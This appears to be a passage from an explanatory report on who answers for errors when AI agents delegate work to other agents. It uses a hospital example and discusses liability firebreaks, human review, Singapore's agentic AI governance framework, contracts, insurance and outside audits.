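Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no contract with C, so B has to verify C's work and obtain signed proof of it. B then gives A its own work and the signed proof. A checks B's work and confirms that B verified C's. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B liable, and B can try to recover the loss from C.

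Tomašev and colleagues accept that a user can't be expected to audit an agent many steps away. For long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to accept that liability.

Under this rule, the hospital could hold the orchestrator's developer to their contract without first proving which agent misread the test report. The rule also gives each company a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. If the orchestrator's developer owes the hospital $25,000 but can recover only $3,000 from the search agent's developer, it has $22,000 to lose from an unreliable search agent.

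The weak point is that a company may have to certify work it can't check. Suppose the search agent had found the failure rate in a private database. The orchestrator could verify the search agent's signature and the format of the answer, but not the rate itself. It would then sign too, and the hospital would receive two valid signatures for a figure that nobody had compared with its source. Tomašev and colleagues would have a trusted third party certify the orchestrator's checking process. That would show that the process is generally sound, but not that the orchestrator had access to the evidence for this claim.

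Some questions also can't be divided into parts that are easy to verify. For example, whether the testers measured the failure rate well is a matter of judgement, so if the hospital delegates only verifiable work, its own experts have to answer that question. Every division creates another handoff, and correct answers to the parts may still not answer the original question.

The payment rules could fail when an error looks plausible. Nobody would challenge 0.2% within a few days, and the hospital might discover the mistake a year after the search agent's developer got its deposit back. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the agent's reputation score would still drop then, but this wouldn't compensate the hospital. Rewarding the majority answer is also risky, because models share errors. If three agents report 0.2% and one correctly reports 2.0%, the correct agent loses its reward.

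Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that verification adds cost and delay, and that agents competing on price may skip it. They propose mandatory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions, and a minimum level of reliability for everyone, so that safety isn't limited to those who can pay for it. They did not test the design, so we don't know how often each participant in the chain would do its share of the checking.

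### Asking a person to sign

A person can understand what is at stake, refuse to go ahead and answer for the decision afterwards. But to check a figure, they need the source, enough knowledge to understand it and enough time. A manager who receives 50 reports a week, each with 20 figures, would need almost 17 hours a week to check them all at one minute per figure.

People also get worse at finding errors as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading reports is a different task, but a manager who sees a false figure in one report out of fifty could easily stop expecting false figures.

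Frequent warnings don't ensure that people will check. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, often because the alerts weren't relevant to the patient. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest letting routine decisions through and requiring more effort from people, such as a written justification, when the system is uncertain or the stakes are high.

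An AI verifier can help people notice what they missed, but they may also defer to it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people judged whether agents had completed tasks on websites, then saw a verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 of their judgements (16.6%), 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. In 31 cases, they changed a success to a failure. The paper concludes that the verifier had found real mistakes, and one participant described going back to the screenshots and not finding the evidence. The manager would likewise benefit more from seeing page 14 beside the figure than from seeing the word "approved".

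The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that they are approving actions without checking them. But if 2% of claims are false, even a perfect reviewer would reject only 2%. The hospital would learn more by planting a few false figures and counting how many the manager catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

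### What official guidance asks for

Under the Singapore framework, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for the agent's actions. Within the organisation, senior leaders are responsible for deciding what agents may be used for, product teams for testing and monitoring them, security teams for protecting them, and users for following the rules and reporting problems.

One of its case studies closely resembles the hospital's chain. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses three agents, mostly in sequence, to draft sections of internal reports. A named owner is accountable for the use of the system, and a separate team builds and maintains it. People who use a draft have to check that it is accurate and complete before they rely on it. The duty to check is clear, but it still falls on the last reader, who needs time and sources to do it.

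Another company in the framework, Dayos, decides how much human checking a task needs by asking how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its IT agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposal. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The hospital could similarly audit a sample of its background facts and require a person to approve each figure behind a large purchase.

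IMDA also recommends giving each agent an identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, though it notes that current identity systems do not work well when agents create other agents.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, asked for information on how to develop and deploy agents securely, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The initiative could help the hospital establish whose agent supplied the 0.2%, but it doesn't settle who should have compared that figure with the test report.

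### Contracts, insurance and outside auditors

Companies can settle that themselves by contract. IMDA advises deployers to make each party's obligations clear, and to reconsider using an agent if the contract leaves gaps. "The supplier shall ensure accuracy" would be too vague for the hospital, because it names neither the check nor the evidence. A more useful contract would divide the work like this:

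- The search agent's developer sends the source and the relevant passage with every figure, and compares the two before passing them on.
- The orchestrator's developer has an independent verifier open the source, and blocks any report with an unverified figure.
- The hospital tells the orchestrator what the report is for and how much money depends on it.
- The manager opens the source herself for any figure behind a large purchase, and has time set aside to do so.

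This arrangement puts a cheap check near the source and a second check with someone who knows the stakes. It costs more than a single check, and the hospital may not have enough bargaining power to secure both. A small hospital might have to choose among standard contracts or limit its agents to work it can check itself.

Insurance can cover the errors that remain. With $25,000 at stake and 2% of figures false, the expected loss per purchase is $500 without a check and $125 with one that catches 75% of errors. An insurer that could see the records could charge a careful hospital less. Otherwise, it would probably make the hospital pay part of each loss, so that the hospital had a reason to check.

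Insurers also have to worry about many customers making the same mistake at once. House fires are mostly independent, but one faulty search agent could mislead thousands of hospitals in the same week. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A hospital's ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover the 0.2%.

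An outside auditor could test the verifier by checking a random sample of the figures it approved against their sources. In a sample of 600, the auditor would expect to find about 12 false figures if the verifier did nothing and about three if it caught 75% of the errors. At a dollar per figure, the audit would cost $600, which many customers could share.

The auditor has to choose the sample and get the documents directly from their publishers. If the developer supplied both, it could leave out the difficult cases. A developer that also chose and paid the auditor might pick a lenient one, so it would be better for the hospitals or their insurers to hire the auditor.
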